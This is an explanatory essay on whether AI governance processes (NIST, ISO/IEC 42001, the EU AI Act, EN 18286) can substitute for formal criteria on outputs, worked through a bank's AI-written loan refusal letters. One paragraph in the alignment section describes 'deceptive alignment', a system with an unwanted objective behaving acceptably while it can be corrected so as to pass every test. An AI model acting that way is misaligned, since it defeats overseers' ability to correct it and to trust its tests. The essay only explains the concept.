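# Governance Processes and Formal Criteria for Testing Whether AI Outputs Meet Norms

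## Governance processes, outputs and criteria

AI governance is how an organisation keeps control of the AI it builds or uses. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as making an inventory of AI systems, classifying the risk of each, applying controls in proportion to that risk and monitoring the systems over time. Much of this work involves setting rules for people, such as who may approve a system, what they must record and how often they must review it. However, law and ethics often place requirements directly on a system's outputs. In the United States, for example, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a scoring model made the decision.

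An organisation can offer two kinds of evidence that its AI meets a requirement. It can show that it followed a sound procedure, or that the system's outputs pass a test. It is not obvious how far evidence about the procedure can substitute for the test.

### A bank and a refused applicant

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide loan applications. A statistical model scores each application, the bank approves those above a cut-off, and a language model writes a letter to everyone else. The bank keeps a risk register, which lists what could go wrong with the system, how badly, and who must prevent it. It also has a model card, a short document describing the model's data, intended use and measured performance. A review board of lawyers, engineers and credit officers approved the system before launch and meets again every quarter. The bank is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international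 standard for managing AI. A large American bank must also satisfy its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies, replaced guidance from 2011 and chiefly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The bank refuses a woman's application. Her letter gives two reasons, a short credit history and high existing debt. She asks the bank whether those are the true reasons.

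The bank can show her many documents, but none of them is about her letter. The register has an entry for the risk of inaccurate letters, the model card gives the scoring model's accuracy over thousands of past cases, and the board's minutes record what its members thought before she applied. The certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, and *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) points out that this standard addresses organisational processes, whereas a technical standard would address only the product. All of these documents may bear on how likely her letter is to be right, but it is hard to say how much.

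Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, uses AI models to decide whom to lend to and at what price. In July 2025 it settled with the state of Massachusetts (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement itself, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that employees who turned applicants down by hand had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked factors that the models used, such as the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college, and an employee who could not find the real reason chose another. According to the settlement, Earnest also deployed a model to generate the reasons automatically. That model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the scoring model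 had declined the application without being able to see how it worked.

Earnest had written policies throughout. One required its compliance officer to receive written certification that any new underwriting criterion complied with the company's fair-lending policy, but according to the Attorney General, no employee ever sent one. Earnest denies the allegations and settled without admitting any of them, so the case shows only what a regulator believes went wrong. A defender of governance processes can fairly reply that, if the allegations are true, the problem was that nobody followed the process. The bank in the example is harder for that defender to answer, because it did everything on its list.

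### The basic terms

A **governance process** consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments, checklists, records and reviews an organisation uses to manage an AI system. For the bank, this means the register, the model card, the board, the certificate and the routines behind them. An **output** is anything the system produces that can affect someone, such as a text, a decision or an action. The refusal and the letter are separate outputs, so one can be faulty while the other is sound. For example, the bank may have had good reasons for refusing the applicant but given her the wrong reasons in the letter.

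A **normative constraint** is a requirement on outputs that comes from law, ethics or policy. Such constraints are usually written in ordinary prose, and careful readers can disagree about whether an output meets them. A **formal criterion** is a mathematically stated condition that outputs either meet or fail, with its scope and threshold fixed in advance. The scope is the range of inputs, users and conditions of use over which the condition must hold, and the threshold is the value that separates passing from failing. If a bank announces that 94 per cent of its letters are accurate, it is reporting a metric, a number measured on outputs. The metric becomes a criterion only if the bank decides, before measuring, which letters count and what percentage is good enough.

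### Two constraints on the bank's system

The first constraint, the true-reasons constraint, is that each letter gives the reasons that actually determined the refusal. American law has a similar requirement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of her car. The lender can simply list "length of residence", for example, without explaining how it counted against her. No fixed number of reasons is required, but according to the commentary,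 more than four are unlikely to help. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

This still leaves the lender some choice, because the commentary accepts several ways of selecting the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who passed at or just above the minimum score, and pick the factors where she falls furthest short. It may instead compare her with the average of all applicants. Suppose she has 10 points for credit history and 20 for debt, that the people who barely passed average 18 and 25, and that all applicants average 20 and 34. She is 8 points short of those who barely passed on credit history and 5 short on debt, but 10 and 14 points short of the average for all applicants. A letter that gave only one reason would therefore name credit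 history under the first method and debt under the second.

The true-reasons constraint is a condition on a single output, whatever method the bank picks. Someone with the applicant's letter and a record of how the system scored her could in principle check whether the letter meets it without looking at any other letter.

The second constraint, the approval-ratio constraint, requires that approval rates not differ between groups beyond a set ratio. Suppose the bank approves 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women. The women's rate is three quarters of the men's, so the system fails if the bank's limit is four fifths. No single refusal reveals the failure, since each of the 55 women the bank turned away may have an accurate letter and a decision that looks reasonable on its own. This constraint differs from the first because it applies to many outputs together, so anyone applying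 it must first decide which outputs to count.

The approval ratio is the bank's own rule and does not state current law. Regulation B used to contain an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that fell harder on one group, whatever the lender had intended. This is known as disparate impact. The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, records that a final rule of April 2026 removed the test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21, and Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* describes a challenge in a Washington court whose written arguments will run into January 2027. A second suit followed in Massachusetts in October, announced in Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) on behalf of the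 National Consumer Law Center, co-counsel for the plaintiffs. The amended rule remained in force in November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). Disparate impact still exists elsewhere in American law, since home loans fall under the Fair Housing Act and some states have their own rules, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes. But a bank that adopts a fixed ratio for all its lending is making a policy choice, which it could later change.

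### Verification and validation

Once the bank has turned a constraint into a criterion, it can still go wrong in verification or validation. **Verification** means showing, by proof or by testing, that a system meets the criterion. **Validation** means showing that the criterion captures what people originally wanted.

Suppose the bank's criterion is that every reason in a refusal letter must come from an approved list. Its engineers can verify this completely by building the software so that it offers no other reasons. Earnest's drop-down menu, as the Attorney General describes it, worked this way. Every notice that an employee filled in from the menu would have met the criterion, even when the real reason was missing from the menu, so the criterion would have been worthless for the applicant's purpose.

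The opposite failure can happen just as easily. The bank might adopt an excellent criterion, such as requiring the letter to list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of those who barely passed, and then find that nobody stored the points for each factor. The criterion would capture, or nearly capture, what the applicant wants to know, but no one could show that her letter meets it.

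The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest requires both a governance process and a check on outputs. Earnest must have methods that confirm the accuracy of its systems for producing reasons and make it possible to check each reason on every individual notice. The settlement calls this "validation", but checking a notice against a stated requirement is verification in the sense just given. Earnest must also build a governance programme with an oversight team, a yearly inventory of models and yearly fair-lending tests.

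### Aligned outputs and aligned goals

Researchers often describe an AI system that respects human norms as "aligned", but they use the word in several senses. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines the aim as making systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and includes governance in that work. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what must be aligned with what. They find three answers in the literature. Some researchers want a system's measurable behaviour to match its developers' intentions. Others want deployed systems, together with their social surroundings, to meet an outside moral standard. A third group is concerned with very advanced future systems, and wants their optimisation target (the state of affairs they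 work to bring about) not to involve taking control away from people.

Outputs are aligned, in the narrow sense that matters for the bank, when they satisfy stated norms. The applicant's letter is aligned with the true-reasons constraint if it gives the reasons that determined the decision to refuse her. We can't infer from this what goals the system that wrote the letter has, or whether the system has any.

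A system's outputs can be aligned when its goals are not, and the reverse. A capable system with an objective its makers would reject has an incentive to behave acceptably while they can correct it. Jha and colleagues note that this is called "deceptive alignment" in the literature. Such a system could pass every test of its outputs. A system with an acceptable objective can still send a false letter because a database held an out-of-date address. The system's goals hardly matter to the refused applicant, since a true letter answers her question whatever produced it. They matter much more where a system can act in ways that no one has tested, because its goals, if it has them, affect what it will do there.

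Even in the narrow sense, the norm must be set before the output is judged. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that people who infer misalignment from a bad result can never be wrong, because they can redescribe almost any harm as unintended afterwards. He makes a comparison with negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. If the refused applicant borrows elsewhere and repays in full, the bank has lost a good customer, but the letter it sent her may still have been true. Großmann is pessimistic about alignment in general because human values conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. But he allows that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and a refusal letter is a plausible candidate.

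Another objection to the narrow sense is that it leaves out politics. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. He locates misalignment in three places: the formal objective may not match the true goal, the people in charge may be unable to see what the system does, and the people affected may want different things. The first two correspond roughly to failures of validation and verification, but the third corresponds to neither. The bank might prefer terse letters that reveal little about its scoring, while the applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again, and a criterion that the bank writes alone will probably suit the bank. LaCroix is right that no test of outputs can settle who should write the norm, but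 that does not make testing pointless once someone has written it.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports a related worry that researchers often treat alignment as a formal property to verify, and use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) in place of the norms themselves. Critics call this practice "safetywashing". Their complaint is basically about validation, since the system passes tests that nobody has shown to measure what the norm demands.

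### Two questions

The applicant's question to the bank raises the more general questions of whether a governance process can replace a formal criterion and what a criterion would have to specify.

Some recent writers doubt that process is enough. According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its deployed system still lacks meaningful controls at the moment it acts. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) similarly argues that an organisation can comply fully with the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, and still not know whether a given system is safe enough for a hospital. These arguments are based on what the frameworks contain and do not establish how often a well-governed bank sends false letters. A process that reliably led to true letters would arguably be sufficient.

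The question about specification involves many choices, although it looks more technical. For the letters, the bank would have to decide which factors count as having determined a refusal, whether omitting a true reason is as bad as including a false one, and how many faulty letters in ten thousand it will tolerate. For the approval ratio, it would have to specify the groups, the period and the required value. Some norms may be impossible to specify this way. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* argues that fairness and proportionality require judgement in context and cannot safely be reduced to a fixed rule without a great deal of simplification. If so, the two questions are connected, because wherever no adequate criterion exists, the bank has to rely on its register and review board, and what those can show matters more.

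## What governance frameworks require and what compliance with them shows

The bank set up its risk register and review board to satisfy particular frameworks, so what they can show depends on what those frameworks require. For a bank that lends in both the United States and the European Union, the four most important instruments are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind the bank's certificate; the EU AI Act; and EN 18286, a European standard that took legal effect in October 2026. Consultants often publish tables that match the clauses of one instrument to those of another. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* objects that these tables obscure differences in legal force, in what each instrument governs and in how it defines risk. A company that complies with one instrument may therefore be further from complying with the rest than the tables suggest.

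An instrument can judge an organisation, an AI system or a single output. None of the four instruments sets a pass mark for outputs, such as a maximum share of false letters. They differ in how firmly they require the bank to set one for itself, and in who can object if the bank chooses badly.

### The NIST framework

NIST published its framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance with four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility for AI risk. Under Map, it describes the system, its purpose and the people it could harm. Under Measure, it chooses metrics and tests the system. Under Manage, it acts on the results, which may mean withdrawing the system. Each function contains subcategories, which are short statements of what the organisation should have achieved.

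Several subcategories concern outputs, at least indirectly. The bank should choose metrics for its most significant risks first, and document any risk that it cannot or will not measure. It should measure performance in conditions similar to actual use. A subcategory on safety comes close to setting a pass mark, because the bank should show that the risk remaining after its precautions does not exceed its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives.

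However, the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST explains by saying that acceptable risk depends on the application and changes over time. An organisation should follow any tolerance already set by its regulators or profession, and define a reasonable one where none exists. One bank could therefore tolerate one false refusal letter in a thousand and another one in twenty, and both could work through every subcategory. One in twenty may be unreasonable, but the framework gives no numerical limit for deciding that.

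In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, which applies more directly to the model that writes the bank's letters. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the profile covers twelve areas of risk and proposes more than two hundred actions. One area is confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a model presents with confidence. An example would be a letter naming a factor that the scoring model never used. The profile proposes ways to look for such errors, but it sets no acceptable rate for them either.

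It is sensible for the NIST framework to leave the number open, since it is meant for everything from film recommendations to medical devices and no single failure rate would suit them all. But this means that when the bank says it follows the framework, it is describing how it chose its pass mark, if it has one, and not what the mark is. NIST offers no certification, so it is possible that nobody outside the bank has checked the claim.

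### ISO/IEC 42001

An outside body can check whether an organisation complies with ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that sets requirements for the organisation, not its product. It has the same structure as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. All three describe a repeating cycle in which an organisation plans, acts, checks the results and makes corrections. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, that impact too. An annex adds thirty-eight controls under nine objectives.

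The bank does not have to adopt all thirty-eight controls. It compares them with its risk assessment and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others. One control requires an organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and to specify criteria for doing so. If the bank has adopted this control but has no criteria, an auditor can report a failure. Because the bank writes the criteria itself, it could satisfy the control by testing only how well the scoring model predicts defaults, without testing any letters.

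The standard does not define which risks are high or unacceptable, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that this must come from context, contract or law. A certificate is still better evidence than the bank's own statement that it follows NIST guidance, because an accredited body examines the management system before issuing the certificate and returns every year for a surveillance audit. Certificates typically last three years.

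The certificate applies only within its scope, which the organisation defines and the auditor reviews. If the scope is "credit-scoring models" and the bank's customer communications department runs the model that writes the letters, the certificate could be valid but not apply to the letters.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of the four that is itself law. It classifies AI systems by their intended purpose and places its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model for its own use is therefore a provider.

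It is less clear whether the letter-writing model is high-risk. The entry in Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate creditworthiness or establish a credit score, and a model that writes letters does neither. The duties cover both models if the bank treats them as one system, but if it treats them as two, it can argue that only the scoring model is high-risk, even though the applicant's complaint is about the letter-writing model. She could still use Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including the main elements of the decision, but contains no test of whether an explanation is true.

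Article 9 has the strongest wording on testing. It requires a provider to run a risk-management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to a level it judges acceptable. It must also test the system before putting it into service. The Act's original 2024 text requires this testing to be done "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

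The Act comes close to requiring a formal criterion, because the provider must define both a metric and a threshold before it tests. The word "probabilistic" suggests a limit on how often the system may fail, such as "no more than 2 per cent of letters name a factor that did not count". The scope of the test depends on the system's intended purpose, though the Act does not specify which inputs or users a test must cover. The provider chooses the threshold, subject only to the requirement that it be appropriate.

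Article 15 similarly requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the levels and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks but contains none itself. Accuracy would most naturally mean that the scoring model's predictions are correct. Even if the model predicted every default, the letters sent to applicants could still give the wrong reasons.

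Article 11 limits the provider's choice, however, by requiring it to draw up technical documentation before the system enters service. An annex details the contents, which must include the metrics the provider used, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit this particular system. That explanation is an argument that the metrics are valid, and an authority that reads the file can reject it. The best defence of the European approach is probably that it makes the provider commit in writing to a standard that others can then challenge.

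The weakness of the defence is that often nobody will read the file. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own conformity without an outside body. An authority may ask for the documents later, but credit applicants have no general right to them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* cites a substantial critical literature, including the argument that the Act relies too heavily on procedural conformity and too little on substantive assessment over time. This criticism is slightly overstated, because Article 9 does require a test with a pass mark, but it is right that the Act contains no public pass mark to compare with the provider's own.

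Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. These must cover design, data, record-keeping, responsibility, and the tests the provider will carry out before, during and after development. A financial institution that must already meet EU rules on internal governance satisfies most of Article 17 by complying with those rules, but it must still meet the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and serious incidents. A bank could therefore meet much of the article with governance arrangements that were not designed for AI.

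None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. These dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. A system that enters service before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The bank's present system could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years if the bank does not change its design significantly.

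### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

EU product law often states requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to standards bodies. A **harmonised standard** is a European standard that these bodies adopt at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the EU, a company that meets the standard gains a **presumption of conformity**, meaning authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption can be overturned, but the company does not have to start by proving that it complies with those requirements.

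The standards for the AI Act are late. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

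The first of these standards was EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The other standards for high-risk AI were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The one on managing AI risk was still a draft in May, when CEN and CENELEC circulated it for comment as *AI Risk Management* (2026).

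The first official way to gain a presumption of conformity under the AI Act is to meet a quality-management standard, which covers the provider's organisation rather than its system's outputs. This may be partly because such a standard was easier to write. Its writers could adapt ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, whereas nobody had a comparable model for testing whether an AI system respects fundamental rights.

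The presumption is also narrower than the publicity might suggest. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", but it singles out Article 17. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) likewise describes a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Under the general rule, as the European Commission restates it in its request for the standards, the presumption applies to Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system itself, and only so far as a standard covers them. Because Article 17 is not among them, lawyers may yet argue about the exact legal basis for a presumption that covers it. Neither publication claims that EN 18286 creates a presumption that a provider's system is accurate or that its thresholds under Article 9 are appropriate.

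The public draft of the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), gives a good idea of what a provider must do, though the final wording may differ. The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO 9001 includes customer expectations in its definition. The provider must identify the legal requirements that apply and translate them into explicit features that engineers can use. These features must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with one another, and possible to verify or validate.

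This would be demanding for the bank. It would have to translate "give the true reasons", which is not yet an explicit feature, into something that might be one, such as "name the two factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of those who barely passed". The draft requires this translation more directly than the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it doesn't supply one, or a way to judge one beyond the general qualities just listed.

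The provisions on testing similarly require the provider to write test plans that include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and to describe the test conditions so that someone else could reproduce them. A bank that follows this clause will have something like a formal criterion on file, but the provider sets the limits and may use another suitable measure instead of a number. For risks to fundamental rights, the draft accepts evidence such as consultation with the people a system may affect, review by independent experts, and trials in real conditions. Such evidence may be better than a poor metric, but an expert's approval is not a condition that each letter either meets or fails.

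The draft's rules on documents show most clearly that CEN-CENELEC's committee wanted auditors to judge the provider's quality management system, not its individual AI systems. The documentation of the quality management system must be common to all the provider's AI systems. It must be addressed to auditors, and the provider must keep enough evidence to give confidence that it carried out its processes as planned. Evidence about a particular AI system belongs in separate technical documentation. An auditor could therefore find the quality management system satisfactory without judging whether the letter writer's error rate was acceptable.

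When a provider discovers that something fails to meet a requirement, it must tell the relevant parties about the failure and what it has done in response. The draft lists authorities, certification bodies, importers, distributors, the provider's representatives, and the organisations that use the system, but not the people affected by the system's outputs. If the bank found that three hundred refusal letters had given false reasons, this clause alone would not require it to notify the recipients.

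### Laws that reward process directly

Some American laws let a company's process count in its favour after something has gone wrong. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. Compliance alone is not enough for this defence, although people sometimes summarise the law as protecting anyone who follows NIST. Finding the violation through testing is a separate route to the same defence.

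It is hard to know what substantial compliance with the NIST profile would mean in court, because the profile consists of suggestions and NIST sets no maximum level of risk. A judge would presumably look at which steps the company took and how seriously it took them. The number of harmful outputs might be evidence that the steps were inadequate, but it could not show directly that the company had failed to meet the profile.

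The Texas act would do little for the refused applicant anyway. It prohibits a short list of practices, including using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but the list does not include giving a false reason in a letter. Under the act, unequal effects on different groups do not by themselves prove intent, so the bank's failure to meet its approval ratio would not be a violation. The act also treats federally insured banks as complying with its rule on discrimination if they comply with banking law.

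Colorado's original AI act, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, tied process to liability more closely. Companies that used AI for important decisions had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that ran a risk-management programme, assessed its systems' impact, reviewed them yearly and gave the required notices gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care. The act also offered a defence to companies that found and cured a violation while following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, so banks can no longer rely on those provisions, but they are still an example of how a legislature can make following a management standard part of a legal defence.

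Such a shield makes sense when the legal duty is a duty of care, because records of risk assessments and reviews are direct evidence of how a company acted. A careful company can still cause harm, and the law often excuses it when it does. But it is a mistake to treat the same records as evidence that no harm occurred. Colorado's presumption was only that the company had taken reasonable care, not that the system's decisions were free of discrimination.

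A lender whose notice is wrong does not violate Regulation B, the federal rule on refusal notices, if the cause was an "inadvertent error". This is a mechanical, electronic or clerical error that happened even though the lender maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. The lender must show that the error was unintentional and correct it as soon as possible after discovering it. Good procedures can therefore excuse the lender, but the notice is still wrong and the applicant is still owed a correct one. The exception probably would not protect a bank whose method of selecting reasons was misconceived, because the official commentary excludes errors of legal judgment. It is less certain how a court would treat errors from a language model that occasionally invents a reason.

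### What an auditor measures against

An outside audit can fill the gap for some failures. If the Massachusetts Attorney General is right about Earnest, an auditor who asked for the missing compliance certifications would have found the problem quickly. But an auditor needs something to compare the evidence with. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for determining how far "the audit criteria are fulfilled", and these criteria are the requirements the audit uses as its reference. They could be formal criteria for outputs, but in an audit of a management system they are mostly requirements on the organisation.

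Suppose two banks each test 500 refusal letters. The first accepts an error rate of up to 2 per cent and finds 7 faulty letters, or 1.4 per cent. The second accepts up to 10 per cent and finds 45, or 9 per cent. Each bank set its limit before testing, documented the method and passed, so an auditor working from a management-system standard could give both a clean report. If each bank refuses 10,000 people a year and the tests are representative, the first will send about 140 faulty letters a year and the second about 900.

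The auditor of the second bank might well complain that 10 per cent is too high. Management-system standards call for organisations to take their legal obligations seriously, and an experienced auditor would know that lenders must give accurate reasons. But the complaint would rest on the auditor's judgement, and another auditor could accept the bank's explanation. If a regulator or a standards body had fixed the limit at 2 per cent, the bank's limit would be too high whatever the auditor thought. A requirement to hire an auditor therefore does not add a pass mark for outputs unless it also sets one, or requires the auditor to assess whether the company's own mark is defensible.

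This matters more as certificates multiply, because they look alike to outsiders. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both concern management systems for AI, and CEN-CENELEC's draft has an annex mapping their clauses to each other. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so the bank's certificate creates no presumption of conformity with any article. Following EN 18286 as well would give the bank a presumption of conformity for its quality management system. Its position on the letters would change little, except that the bank would have had to write down in testable form what the law requires of its system.

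### What the bank's certificate makes true

The bank can now give the applicant a more exact answer about its certificate. The table lists statements the bank might want to make to her and the evidence each would need.

| What the bank might say | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "An accredited body audited our AI management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met ISO/IEC 42001." | The certificate |
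| "That management system covers the model that wrote your letter." | The scope of the certificate and the bank's inventory of systems |
| "We decided how to test our letters before we tested them." | The test plan with its date, provided the bank adopted the relevant control |
| "Our letters stayed within the error rate we had set." | The test results |
| "The error rate we set is acceptable." | An argument from law or policy, which someone outside the bank can challenge |
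| "Our system meets the AI Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy." | Technical documentation and test results for this system |
| "Your letter gives the true reasons for our refusal." | A comparison of the letter with the record of how the system scored her |

On its own, the certificate supports only the first sentence. It makes the third more likely, since an auditor may have looked for a test plan, but the auditor may have checked only other systems' plans. The fourth is about all the letters together. Even if it is true, the permitted error rate still allows some false letters, and hers may be one of them.

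She asked about the last sentence, which the bank can check only if it stored the points for each factor and decided which factors count as reasons. It may have done both because ISO/IEC 42001 led it to keep better records, in which case the certificate helped her indirectly. That would be true even if the letter were false, because the records would show which reasons the bank should have given.

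## What makes a criterion formal

To compare the applicant's letter with the record of her scores, the bank needs a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it. It can write this rule as a condition φ(x, y, c) that is either true or false. Here x is the system's input, such as her application, y is its output, such as her letter, and c is whatever else the answer depends on, including the points the scoring model gave her on each factor and the averages the bank compares them with.

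People easily forget the context, but they often cannot evaluate the condition without it. If the bank retrained its scoring model in May, a letter that would have given the true reasons in March could give false ones in June, even for an identical application. Someone who read only the application and the letter could not notice the difference.

The condition becomes a criterion once the bank also sets the scope and the threshold. "φ is true for every refusal the bank issues in 2027" is a criterion, and so is "φ is true for at least 98 per cent of them". Both are formal because two people with the same facts must reach the same verdict, even if that verdict isn't useful.

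### Three levels

An organisation can impose a condition on each output, on the distribution of outputs, or on a sequence of actions. For a condition on each output, φ(x, y, c) must be true in every case in scope. If even one letter fails the condition, the criterion is not met, and the bank can find and correct that letter.

To check a condition on the distribution, the organisation calculates a number from many outputs and compares it with a threshold. The approval ratio and a tolerated error rate both work this way, although the error rate is based on a condition that applies to single letters.

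A condition on a sequence applies to an ordered series of inputs, outputs and contexts, (x₁, y₁, c₁), (x₂, y₂, c₂) and so on. Suppose the bank's system can also ask applicants for missing documents. The bank might require the system to ask for a missing document at least fourteen days before refusing an application as incomplete. A refusal could break this rule and still be accurate, because the document was missing, so someone would have to read the whole correspondence to find the fault. Conditions on sequences matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, because a series of individually harmless steps can cause damage.

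### The bank's constraints as formulas

For the true-reasons constraint, the bank can calculate how far the applicant fell short on each factor, compared with the people who barely passed. Let K(c) be the two factors with the largest shortfalls, and let R(y) be the reasons that the letter gives. For any refusal, the condition is:

φ(x, y, c) is true if and only if R(y) = K(c)

The applicant fell 8 points short on credit history and 5 on debt. If she also fell 2 points short on length of residence, K(c) contains credit history and debt. Her letter names exactly those two, so it passes.

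A letter that named credit history and length of residence would fail. So would a letter that named only credit history, although the bank could allow this by requiring only that R(y) contain nothing outside K(c). Applying the formula also requires someone to read the letter and determine R(y). If the language model writes "you have not been borrowing for long", the bank must decide whether that means a short credit history. It can avoid this by having ordinary software insert the reasons from a list, so that the model writes only the surrounding text.

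The approval-ratio constraint applies to a batch of decisions. Suppose that in one quarter the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and approves 300 in the first group and 210 in the second. The ratio of the approval rates is:

(210 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (300 ÷ 1,000) = 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

This fails a threshold of 0.80, which the bank borrowed from the four-fifths rule in American employment practice. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York hiring law, describes it as a rule of thumb under which investigators presume that discrimination may be occurring, and look further, if a group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the baseline.

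The bank would have passed if it had approved 240 people in the second group, thirty more than it did. It would also have passed if it had approved only 262 in the first group, since 0.21 ÷ 0.262 is just over 0.80. The criterion does not distinguish between approving more people in one group and rejecting more in the other. It can also conflict with other measures of fairness.

The bank must also say whether the criterion applies to these 2,000 applications or to the system's behaviour in general. The 2,000 applications fail it. But if the applicants are a random sample of the people who might apply, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying ratio runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. The system's long-run ratio might therefore be acceptable even though this quarter's was not.

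### Differential privacy

Computer scientists have turned part of the norm "protect people's privacy" into a formal criterion called **differential privacy**, although the norm sounds at least as hard to formalise as "give the true reasons". The criterion applies to procedures that publish statistics about personal data. NIST reports that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used it successfully.

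The idea is that a published result should be almost as likely whether or not any particular person's data went into it. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose the bank publishes statistics about the people it refuses, and a result the applicant would dislike has a 10 per cent probability without her data. With an ε of 0.1, her data can raise that probability to about 11 per cent at most; with an ε of 1, to about 27 per cent. An ε of 10 would allow the probability to be multiplied by roughly 22,000, so the guarantee is almost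 worthless.

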